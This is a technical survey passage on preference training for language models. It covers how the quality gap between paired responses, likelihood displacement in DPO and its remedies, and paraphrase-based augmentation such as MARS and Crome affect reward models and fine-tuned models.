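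Pang and colleagues report that their method outperformed DPO and several of its variants on three benchmarks, with the largest gains in AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate. For many of the comparisons, they used models that SimPO's developers had trained and released, so differences in training could account for some of the gain.

The same rule would suit only the upper pair in a chain, where the model would imitate the best response if the two were close. If the lower pair were close, the model would imitate the middle response even though a better one is available for the same prompt.

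*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) filters out ambiguous and noisy pairs, fills each training batch with pairs of varied margins, and adds a loss term that pushes preferred and dispreferred responses further apart. It reports higher win rates than with DPO or SimPO. Its varied batches are roughly the opposite of MixDPO's schedule, which groups pairs with similar gaps in the same batch. Since both papers report improvements, the order of the pairs may not be the cause.

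Other evidence on easy-to-hard training, also called curriculum learning, is mixed. Pang and colleagues found that training on sorted pairs beat training on randomly ordered ones on AlpacaEval 2. But when Zhang and colleagues tested CurriDPO, a 2024 curriculum method, it produced slightly lower win rates than ordinary training on the same data. Llama-3.1-8B trained with CurriDPO beat its starting point in 75% of AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 78% after ordinary training. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 62% and 64%. *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization* (2026) describes an easy-to-hard schedule for models that reason about images, but its method first removes every pair whose scores differ by less than a set minimum, so the model never trains on the hardest comparisons.

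A chain has a natural curriculum, with the original pair first and the two narrower pairs afterwards. None of these experiments tried it.

### Why the results differ

The studies use the word "gap" for different quantities, and they don't all keep the prompts the same when they change it.

| Study | Measure of the gap | Same prompts at every gap? | What worked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Reward-model score | Yes | Wide, by a small margin |
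| Xiao and colleagues | Reward-model score, in standard deviations | Yes | Fairly wide, without the lowest-scoring response |
| *AIR* | Judge's score from 0 to 9 | No | 2 or 3 points |
| Pang and colleagues | Ratings in the dataset | No | Wide |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit reward of another model | No | Smallest, including negative gaps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Influence, then implicit reward and loss difference | No | Medium |

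Outside scores and implicit rewards often disagree about which pairs are close. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between them, and some pairs with large positive implicit gaps had strongly negative gaps under a reward model. By contrast, implicit gaps from a 1-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model agreed closely. Outside scores can also disagree with each other, as pairs with the widest gap under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another. A pair that Qi and colleagues would call close might therefore count as wide in *AIR*. Huang and colleagues proposed their alignment-potential metric because of such contradictions.

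Selecting pairs by their gap also changes which prompts are in the dataset. An easy factual question may get four nearly equal answers, while a hard programming task gets one good answer and three bad ones. A dataset of narrow gaps would contain more easy questions. The experiments by Pan et al. and Xiao et al. avoid this problem, which is a reason to trust them more on the effect of the gap itself.

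Widening the gap also tends to raise the absolute quality of the preferred response. On a five-point scale, two responses can differ by four points only if the better one has the top score, while two poor responses can differ by half a point. Pang and colleagues' wide-gap pairs therefore probably had better preferred responses. This could explain much of those pairs' advantage, since the gap mattered little when Pan and colleagues held the preferred response fixed.

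Close pairs are also mislabeled more often. Suppose a judge's score for each response has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the true gap is two points, the judge puts the responses in the wrong order 8% of the time. If it is half a point, that rises to 36%. Some of the evidence against narrow gaps is therefore evidence against bad labels. A synthetic middle response is ranked by how it was made, so its label can be reliable even when the gap is narrow. If the editor corrected the Eiffel Tower's date and changed nothing else, the order is right however small the improvement. But if many edits fail, many of the labels will again be wrong.

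Selected and synthetic pairs differ most in their text. When two independently written responses have nearly equal scores, their irrelevant differences can easily obscure the small difference in quality. A synthetic middle response can be close to its neighbour in both quality and wording. DCRM is meant to measure this distinction between the two kinds of pairs. Selection experiments therefore test narrow gaps under unfavourable conditions. A more informative experiment would keep the prompt and the preferred response fixed and compare two dispreferred responses with the same score, one selected from independent samples and the other made by editing.

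## When the two responses are too similar

An edited response usually shares most of its words with the original. DPO can fail on such pairs, typically through likelihood displacement, in which training lowers the probability of the preferred response. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "1889" and 0.03 to "1899" for the year in the Eiffel Tower answer. After some training, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.0003. The right year was 20 times as likely as the wrong one and is now 1,000 times as likely, so at $\beta=0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.52. But the model now gives the right year half as often, and a probability of 0.33 has moved to other continuations, such as "1887".

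Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call the displacement benign if probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as rewordings of the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

### What one training step does

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make each response more likely. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

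$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)\approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big),$$

where $C$ is a positive number. The first change minus the second is $C\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, so the gap between the responses never shrinks. But the preferred response itself becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$.

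Shared text makes the two gradients point in similar directions, which raises $g_w\cdot g_l$. Similarity isn't enough by itself, because the dispreferred gradient also has to be longer than the preferred one. It has to be more than 3.3 times as long if the cosine between them is 0.3, but only about 5% longer if the cosine is 0.95. Yuan and colleagues found that the dispreferred gradient often is longer. If the preferred gradient is longer instead, both responses can become more likely, which is bad if the aim was to suppress harmful text. These formulas describe one pair in isolation. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) notes that batching several pairs and using AdamW, the usual optimiser, both change the actual update.

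The damage is mainly to the words after the edit. If two answers differ only in the year and both continue "for the World's Fair in Paris", the terms for everything before the year cancel exactly in the DPO loss. *TAB-PO* (2026) notes a drawback of this, which is that DPO doesn't help if the model is unsure of the shared opening. At the year, training raises the probability of "1889" and lowers that of "1899".

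After the year, the two answers contain the same words, and training pushes each word's probability up in the preferred answer and down in the dispreferred one. The strength of each push is 1 minus the word's current probability. Suppose the model gives "for" a probability of 0.9 after "1889" in the preferred answer and 0.7 after "1899" in the dispreferred one. The upward push then has a strength of 0.1, and the downward push has a strength of 0.3. Because the contexts are so alike, both pushes largely affect the same prediction, so "for" becomes less likely in the correct answer too.

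If the carry-over is complete and there are only two candidates for the next word, "for" loses 0.04 in log-probability for every 0.43 that the year gains. Eleven such words would cancel the gain, and real responses often have hundreds of words after an edit. Yuan and colleagues prove the general pattern for a single changed token, assuming that the model assigns a higher probability to the shared words after the preferred version of that token.

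In another test, GPT-2 small was trained to label the sentiment of tweets. Training made the preferred response more likely when the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". It made the preferred response less likely when both responses continued with "sentiment", and the probability fell further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

### DPO-Positive

The first well-known remedy came from Pal and colleagues' *Smaug* (2024). As Yuan and colleagues recount, Pal's team saw preferred responses become less likely when the edit distance within each pair was small. They proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

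$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\lambda\max(0,-\hat r_w)\big).$$

The penalty is zero as long as the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. Below that point, the loss weights any further fall in $\hat r_w$ by $1+\lambda$. In the example with the two years, $\lambda=50$ raises the loss from 0.52 to 3.1, above the 0.69 at which training began, so making "1889" less likely no longer reduces the loss.

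Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, used DPO-Positive at this strength for a Polish language model, after trying DPO and four other methods. They say studies have found it better than DPO, particularly when the edit distance between the two responses is small. Their own model is a weak test of that, because they discarded every pair whose scores differed by less than two points out of ten.

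### Displacement without shared text

Razin and colleagues found that DPO can make the preferred response less likely even when both responses are single words and share no text. They asked three models whether they agreed with a statement, and trained each model on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

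This happens because of how a model chooses its next word. It condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and scores each word by taking the dot product of that embedding and the word's own vector. Suppose the vectors record how negative and how emphatic a word is, with (3, 0) for "No", (4, 2) for "Never" and (−3, 0) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between their vectors, (−1, −2). This changes the score of "No" by −3, that of "Never" by −8 and that of "Yes" by +3. "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but "Yes" gains even more, because "Never" is more negative than "No" and moving away from it makes the model less negative.

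Yuan and colleagues prove that one-word pairs behave well when the hidden embedding is fixed and only the word vectors change. In a real model both change, so Razin and colleagues' result is the better guide.

### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of which pairs cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity or CHES. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings at every position in the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

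$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

This has the same form as the gradient condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall.

They tested the prediction by training three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, chosen from five points in the range of CHES scores. The higher the score, the more the likelihood of the preferred responses fell, though it rose at the lowest scores. Edit distance did not predict these drops. When the pairs were sorted by edit distance instead, the preferred responses became more likely in almost every set.

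The formula suggests an explanation for the apparent conflict between that result and the warning about small edits. In a near-copy, $H_l$ almost equals $H_w$, so the score is close to zero and each step changes little. Pairs with a longer dispreferred response score much higher, because almost all hidden embeddings have positive products with each other and every extra token adds to the first term. UltraFeedback's responses also come from different models, so even its closest pairs may differ more than an original and its edited version. For middle responses, this suggests that cutting words is riskier than adding them. In the Eiffel Tower chain, the edit in the upper pair adds a phrase, so that pair should be fairly safe.

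### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

Displacement made two chat models less likely to refuse unsafe requests when Razin and colleagues tried to train them to refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. But the models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model ranked those pairs. After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on test prompts dropped by similar amounts.

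A preference between two refusals resembles the preference for "No" over "Never". After adjusting for length, pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers had higher CHES scores than mixed pairs. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the damage and raised refusal rates, but keeping more than 15% brought the problem back. Adding a supervised term, which directly rewards imitation of the preferred response, also prevented the damage but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

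### The pull of the dispreferred response

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, trace displacement to the logarithm in the loss. Halving the dispreferred response's probability from 0.0001 to 0.00005 reduces the loss as much as doubling the preferred response's probability from 0.4 to 0.8. The halving is a tiny change to the model, and training can repeat it indefinitely, so DPO can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by suppressing the dispreferred response alone. DPO-Positive has the same weakness in principle, because its penalty for any given fall in the preferred response's probability is finite, while the reward for suppressing the dispreferred response has no limit.

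Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the dispreferred response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and original values. With an equal mixture, this value can't drop below half the original probability, so suppressing the response further soon does little to reduce the loss. As long as the loss falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least half of its original probability. Cho and colleagues report that Bounded-DPO outperforms both DPO-Positive and DPO with a supervised term.

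Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (whose later title refers to "catastrophic preference shift") that the lost probability mostly goes to whichever response was already most likely under the model. In a small demonstration, they sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the single most likely response. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted response more likely. If that response is wrong, preference training reinforces an existing mistake that isn't in any of the preference pairs.

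*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on one pair also changes the probabilities of similar responses in other pairs, and suggested this "semantic spillover" as a cause of displacement. A chain is an extreme case, since its pairs share a prompt and most of their text. A fall in the best response's probability is a clearer sign of failure than a fall in the middle response's, because the middle response is the rejected one in the upper pair and training on that pair is meant to lower its probability.

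### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to add a supervised term, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, to the loss, with $\alpha$ large enough to have an effect but not so large that the term dominates the loss. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, which Cho and colleagues describe as common settings, the supervised term pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. Its relative strength also grows during training, because DPO's push fades once the model ranks the pair correctly, while the supervised push does not. In their analysis of a single pair, setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 or below did not fix DPO's problem, while setting it to 10 pulled the model far from the reference.

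Pang and colleagues compared several remedies on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, using Llama-3-8B. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned starting model) | 3.7% |
| DPO | 9.4% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 4.3% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.5% |
| DPO on the half of the data selected by CHES | 6.2% |
| DPO on the 90% selected by CHES | 8.1% |
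| MixDPO | 14.4% |

The supervised term and DPO-Positive lost most of DPO's improvement. This result comes from only one benchmark, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. But it fits Razin and colleagues' suggestion that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where many different answers are good. In those cases, a remedy restricts the model without preventing any harm. MixDPO, which uses imitation only on close pairs, did better.

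Filtering by CHES also takes computing time. Scoring 60,000 pairs took about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, longer than the 40 minutes needed to train on them.

Another approach protects shared tokens directly. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) penalises only the key tokens in the faulty version of a program, so training no longer lowers the probability of the unchanged code after a bug. *GAW-PO* (2026) instead weakens the penalty on any dispreferred token whose gradient resembles that of the preferred response. It also protects tokens whose gradients resemble those of preferred responses across the dataset.

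Removing shared tokens from both responses may discard too much. When Lai and colleagues did this with their therapy model, it gave in to the child in about eight more of the 182 test replies, and its replies became longer and more repetitive. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) removes only the shared opening, which should make no difference in plain DPO because the opening's terms already cancel.

More recent proposals change the training objective or the way the model learns from close pairs:

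- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few outlier tokens with very large falls. Its extra loss term kept the preferred responses at about the same likelihood throughout DPO training.
- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's measure of how far the model has drifted from the reference.
- *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses close pairs only to test small trial changes to the parameters. A good change makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely.

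### Choosing a direction with APO

A supervised term always pushes the preferred response up, which is a mistake if the model already writes better answers. Anchored Preference Optimization or APO, from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, lets the trainer choose the direction with one of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(\hat r_w)+\sigma(\hat r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(\hat r_w)-\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l).$$

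APO-zero makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, which suits preferred responses that are better than the model's own. If they are worse, APO-down is suitable, since it makes both responses less likely but reduces the likelihood of the dispreferred one more.

APO-zero doesn't rule out displacement. At the first step its gradient points in the same direction as DPO's, so the same pairs can lower the preferred response's probability. After that, DPO keeps pushing the two responses equally hard, while APO-zero's push on each response weakens as that response's implicit reward moves away from zero. Once the dispreferred response has reached an implicit reward of −2 while the preferred one is still at 0, APO-zero pushes the preferred response up 2.4 times as hard as it pushes the other down.

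D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared the losses on CLAIR, their dataset of Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers that GPT-4 Turbo had minimally revised. Before this training, Llama scored 41.5% on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The best of 18 saved versions of the model gained 7.65 points with APO-zero and 0.55 with DPO, but scored 1.05 points lower with APO-down. On a second set of questions, APO-zero gained 5.95 points and DPO gained 5.05, so the size of APO-zero's advantage is uncertain.

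APO requires someone to know how the preferred responses compare with the model's own, and a wrong choice makes results substantially worse. Averaged over all 18 versions, APO-down lowered the first score by 5.22 points.

CH-Wang and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results on revision chains with APO-down. The quality of the preferred responses may explain the difference. GPT-4 Turbo's revisions were better than Llama's own answers. CH-Wang's chains contained Llama's own revisions, and the model had already learned to imitate the final ones. Most of the preferred responses in those chains were half-revised drafts, probably worse than what the model could now write. A chain might therefore need APO-down for its lower pair and APO-zero for its upper pair. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing the loss for each pair separately but didn't test this.

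### The case for small differences

Razin and colleagues advise trainers to collect pairs with clearly distinct responses, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend the smallest possible contrast, because DPO will learn any difference that lowers the loss, including irrelevant ones. Huang and Goyal's DCRM measure rests on the same idea. As a control, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write the preferred responses from scratch instead of revising Llama's answers. DPO on these pairs lowered the MixEval-Hard score by at least 5 points in every saved version of the model, and APO-zero also lowered it.

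The two recommendations are compatible if "distinct" refers to the property that training is meant to change and "small" refers to differences in everything else. If that property is whether the model refuses, a refusal and a compliant answer are distinct even when they share most of their wording. Two refusals are not distinct in this sense, however different their wording, so training the model away from one of them may also make it less likely to refuse. When the goal is accuracy, an edit that corrects a date gives a good contrast, while one that only polishes the style of an already correct answer gives a poor one.

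Even a good contrast needs a suitable loss. With plain DPO, small edits are safest near the end of a response, where little shared text follows, and when they don't make the response shorter. For an early edit in a long response, the trainer has more reason to use APO-zero or to exempt the shared words from the penalty. If the lost probability would go to other acceptable answers, plain DPO may be the better choice, as it was in Pang and colleagues' comparison. A safer method is preferable, even if it is weaker, when that probability could go to harmful compliance or a wrong dose of medicine.

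A chain adds no displacement at the first step if both new pairs are in the same batch, because their gradients add up to the original pair's. If the trainer shuffles the pairs into different batches or keeps only one, a narrow pair's gradient is applied without the other's. DPO already computes the log-probability of every preferred response, so a trainer can plot it during training to see displacement.

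## Paraphrasing as the alternative

Adding a middle response makes the two responses in each pair more alike. Paraphrasing rewords a response while keeping its meaning, so it produces new pairs without narrowing the quality gap. The paraphrase keeps the original's label, so a paraphrase of the dispreferred response should still rank below the preferred one.

In the Eiffel Tower pair, the dispreferred response is "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1899." One paraphrase is "In 1899, builders completed the Eiffel Tower." Turning the original into this paraphrase takes seven word edits, which is the maximum for two seven-word texts and the same number needed to reach the preferred response. But the paraphrase contains the same error, so it is no better or worse than the original. The middle response, "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889", is only one edit from the original and much better.

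A reward model learns different things from paraphrases and from middle responses. Suppose a trainer rewords both responses several times and pairs every version of one with every version of the other. The better response always has the right year and the added phrase about the World's Fair, while the wording changes from pair to pair. A reward model can learn that "builders completed" and "was finished" should score the same. It can't learn how much of the preference to credit to the year and how much to the phrase, because they always appear together. The middle response separates the year from the phrase but keeps the wording fixed, so the model learns nothing about wording from it.

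A trainer can also pair a response with its own paraphrase and label the pair a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the usual loss for a tie is

$$\ell_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

### How reward models react to rewording

*reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models by changing the form of RewardBench's prompts and responses while preserving their meaning, or at least which response is better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as having 28 transformations. Some are designed to be harmless, such as adding quotation marks or spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, including paraphrases, typos and translation into Spanish and back. A few target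 particular subjects, for example by adding the comment "# bad" after each line of the better program.

The benchmark's data weren't public, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark. Their ordinary reward model, built on Gemma-2-9B and trained on UltraFeedback, ranked 81% of RewardBench pairs correctly but only 60% of the transformed ones, where guessing would get 50%. The 60% is an average across paraphrasing and other transformations, so the drop doesn't show how much paraphrasing alone contributes. Some of the other transformations, such as deleting a word, can damage the text.

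*reWordBench* also reports that regularisation, an extra penalty during training, partly fixes the problem. The penalty made reward models more consistent, and using those reward models in alignment led to outputs that judge models rated higher.

### MARS: more paraphrases for uncertain pairs

Paraphrasing every pair equally often spends much of the effort on comparisons that the reward model already gets right. Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, instead put more paraphrases where the model is unsure. Before each pass through the data, the current reward model scores both responses in every pair. If $\Delta_i$ is the reward margin of pair $i$, its share of the paraphrasing budget is

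$$q_i=\frac{\exp(-\tau|\Delta_i|)}{\sum_j\exp(-\tau|\Delta_j|)},$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the budget favours close pairs. A small paraphrasing model based on T5 then rewords the responses. With $n_w$ paraphrases of the preferred response and $n_l$ of the dispreferred one, a pair grows into as many as $(n_w+1)(n_l+1)$ pairs, so two paraphrases of each turn one pair into nine. The reward model trains on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats.

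The formula uses the size of the margin but not its sign, so a pair that the model confidently ranks in the wrong order gets as few paraphrases as one it confidently ranks correctly. This may be a sensible precaution against mislabelled pairs, but it fits poorly with the stated aim of targeting the model's failures.

The budget may also have been split almost evenly across pairs in practice. The experiments used $\tau=0.1$ and 2,000 paraphrases per round for 1,000 pairs, so a pair with a margin of 0 gets only 22% more paraphrases than a pair with a margin of 2. Since paraphrases come in whole numbers, both pairs could easily end up with two.

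The theoretical argument is about curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the model's parameters change. For a linear reward model, each pair's curvature is proportional to

$$c(\Delta)=\sigma(\Delta)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big),$$

the same $p(1-p)$ factor as in the Fisher information of a comparison. It is 0.25 at a margin of 0, 0.10 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, so close pairs dominate.

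Bhattacharjee and colleagues assume that every original pair has a margin of at least $\gamma_o$ and every added pair a margin of at most $\gamma_a$, which is smaller. They also assume that the added pairs vary at least $\beta$ times as much as the original ones in every direction. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the final dataset is original, then

$$I_{\text{new}}\succeq\Big[\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\beta\,\frac{c(\gamma_a)}{c(\gamma_o)}\Big]I_{\text{orig}}.$$

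$I_{\text{orig}}$ and $I_{\text{new}}$ are the average curvatures before and after augmentation, and $\succeq$ means "at least as large in every direction". With $\gamma_o=2$, $\gamma_a=0.5$, half of the data original and $\beta=1$, curvature rises by at least 62%. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the lower bound is 0.95 times the original curvature, so the theorem does not guarantee a gain.

The theorem's assumption about margins doesn't describe MARS very well. A faithful paraphrase should have about the same margin as its original, so MARS gets close pairs by rewording pairs that were already close. The theorem assumes that no such pairs exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that this assumption is a simplification and treat such pairs as outliers.

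A bigger problem is that the theorem doesn't require new wording. Exact copies of the close pairs would raise the curvature just as well, so the theorem supports giving close pairs more weight, not paraphrasing them. Higher curvature also doesn't mean more information about what people want, because nobody makes a new comparison. If the label on a close pair is wrong, MARS repeats the error in the paraphrases it adds.

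They trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small text model, as a reward model on three datasets. MARS gave higher accuracy on all three test sets than training without augmentation, uniform paraphrasing, and West-of-N, which pairs the best and worst of several sampled responses. They then used the reward models to train two small language models by reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge. The table shows how often the MARS version won.

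| Language model | Dataset | Against uniform paraphrasing | Against West-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | HH-RLHF | 51% | 52% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 58% | 54% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | UltraFeedback | 51% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HH-RLHF | 52% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 53% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | UltraFeedback | 52% | 54% |

All six comparisons with uniform paraphrasing favour MARS, which is some evidence of a real effect, but in five of them its win rate is between 51% and 53%. Distinguishing a true win rate of 51% from 50% takes about 10,000 individual comparisons. One would also expect small gains if the two budgets were nearly the same. A baseline that repeated the close pairs without rewording them would show whether the paraphrases matter at all, but none was included.

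The paper's original subtitle was "Margin-Aware Reward-Modeling with Self-Refinement", where "self-refinement" meant retraining the reward model on its own hard cases, not having a model rewrite its responses. The revised version, *MARS* (2026), is subtitled "Margin and Semantic-Aware Data Augmentation for Reward Modeling". It still favours close pairs but adds semantic distance as a second criterion, to sharpen the contrast between preferred and dispreferred responses. It reports improvements over existing baselines, and its tests now include RewardBench and AlpacaEval. If the distance comes from embeddings, the new criterion could undervalue pairs like the Eiffel Tower one, where the important difference is a single digit.

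MARS is consistent with Pang and colleagues' finding that close pairs can destabilise DPO. It trains a reward model, which doesn't generate responses and so isn't subject to likelihood displacement.

### Crome: better, worse and equal

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, combines rewrites that change quality with pairs of answers that should tie. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five attributes of a good answer to a question, such as accuracy and completeness. It then improves a dispreferred answer or worsens a preferred one in a single attribute, changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to score improved versions above their originals and worsened versions below them.

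In the Eiffel Tower pair, making the dispreferred response more accurate would produce the middle response. But Crome compares a rewrite only with its own original, so it trains on the middle and dispreferred responses as a pair and leaves out the pair of preferred and middle responses.

Such rewrites often change the length or style as well as the intended attribute. Crome's ties are there to stop the reward model from learning those side effects. One might expect the ties to be paraphrases, but the main version of Crome instead takes two answers to the same question and puts them under an unrelated one. If the question is how to boil an egg, both Eiffel Tower responses are useless, and the longer one shouldn't score higher for being longer. These pairs need no rewriting, so no rewrite can accidentally change their meaning. Training adds the tie loss on them to the ordinary preference loss,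 with equal weight. (The printed formula has the wrong sign in front of the tie term.)

A filter then keeps only the pairs that a reward model trained on the original data gets wrong or is unsure about. Let $p$ be the probability that this model gives to the second response being better, and let $t$ be 1 or 0 for a preference and 0.5 for a tie. The pair stays if

$$|p-t|>0.2.$$

The filter keeps a preference pair if the model gives the intended order a probability below 80%, and a tie if $p$ is outside the range from 30% to 70%. Unlike MARS, this favours pairs that the model confidently gets wrong. When a rewrite fails and its label is wrong, the filter also keeps the pair, because a good baseline model's prediction doesn't match the label. Crome uses separate verification to catch these failures.

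Crome starts from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs and generates roughly 600,000 quality-changing pairs and 60,000 ties. After filtering, the full training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original, so more than three quarters of the generated pairs are discarded.

These are the accuracies, in percent, for Gemma-2-9B reward models that compare two responses directly. RRM is an earlier method that adds answers from other prompts.

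| Training data | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Crome improves results only on unfamiliar or altered text, not on data like its training set. On RewardBench, its lead over RRM comes mostly from safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). Across three base models and two types of reward model, it led RRM by 1.1 to 5.5 points on average, although its score on ordinary chat was slightly lower in five of the six cases. When each reward model chose the best of 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and RRM's 22%, and the rest were ties.

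The quality of the rewriting model seems to matter a lot. When the open model Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues read this as a sign that the method works with a weaker model, which is true, but its lead fell by at least half on both benchmarks.

They also compared several kinds of tie, and every kind beat using only quality-changing pairs. The unrelated-question ties did best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best kind came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style. This is almost the same edit as in BMC, which ranks the result above the dispreferred response instead of tying it with the preferred one. Paraphrase ties helped but didn't come first on either benchmark. Srivastava and colleagues say this is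 because rewording can change the content by accident and because a paraphraser's variations don't resemble the variety in real responses.

### New responses instead of new wording

Another way to expand a dataset is to sample new responses and label them. Tao and colleagues used several versions of this method as text baselines for LENS, which generates embeddings instead of text. Their results depended heavily on the labels. The table gives scores on the HH-RLHF test also used for LENS, with the original 1,000 pairs expanded up to eightfold.

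| Source of the new labels | Original data | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-trained external reward model | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| The language model, acting as judge | 1.49 | 1.48 | 1.59 | 1.77 |
| The reward model's own scores | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.63 |
| The language model's own likelihoods | 1.49 | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.32 |

The extra data did harm when it was labeled using likelihoods. On summaries of Reddit posts, eight times the data raised the score from 0.69 to 1.23 with the external reward model's labels, but lowered it to 0.62 with likelihood labels. The scoring may favor the external labels, since a reward model also does the final scoring, but that wouldn't explain why the score fell with likelihood labels.

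Paraphrasing is attractive mainly because it avoids the labelling step. However, none of these baselines used paraphrases, so the table doesn't show whether rewording 1,000 pairs would work as well as labelling new responses.

### Where paraphrasing goes wrong

The inherited label is reliable only if the paraphrases preserve the meaning of the original responses. Suppose a paraphraser changes the dispreferred response to "The Eiffel Tower dates from the late nineteenth century", which is vague but true. If it also changes "for the World's Fair" to "after the 1889 World's Fair", the preferred response becomes false. Together, these seemingly minor changes reverse which response should be preferred.

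Close pairs are the most vulnerable, because even a slight change in meaning can erase the small gap between the two responses. MARS paraphrases these pairs the most, and its filter removes degenerate and very short paraphrases but doesn't check their meaning. *reWordBench* also doesn't strictly guarantee that its paraphrases are equivalent. It relies on small manual checks, so some of the apparent errors on it could be correct reactions to a changed meaning.

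A paraphraser also has a style of its own. If it rewords mostly preferred responses, a reward model can learn to recognise that style instead of judging quality. Rewording preferred and rejected responses equally often prevents this, but MARS fixes only the total number of paraphrases per pair, not how many each response gets. Even with an equal split, the data varies less than real writing. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models made texts more formal or removed HTML tags while rewriting them for other reasons.

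Cautious paraphrasing has the opposite problem of changing too little. A version that swaps "finished" for "completed" is safe but nearly a duplicate, so training on it is much like training on the original pair twice. This is easy to overlook because two paraphrases of each response turn one pair into nine, even though all nine rely on the same human judgement.

### Choosing between a paraphrase and a middle response

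Generation cost gives little reason to choose between paraphrases and synthetic intermediate responses. A small paraphraser is cheap to run, but GPT-4's edits for BMC cost only about 1.4 cents each. Crome's ten rewrites per pair cost more, but its ties, which pair existing responses with an unrelated question, need no new text.

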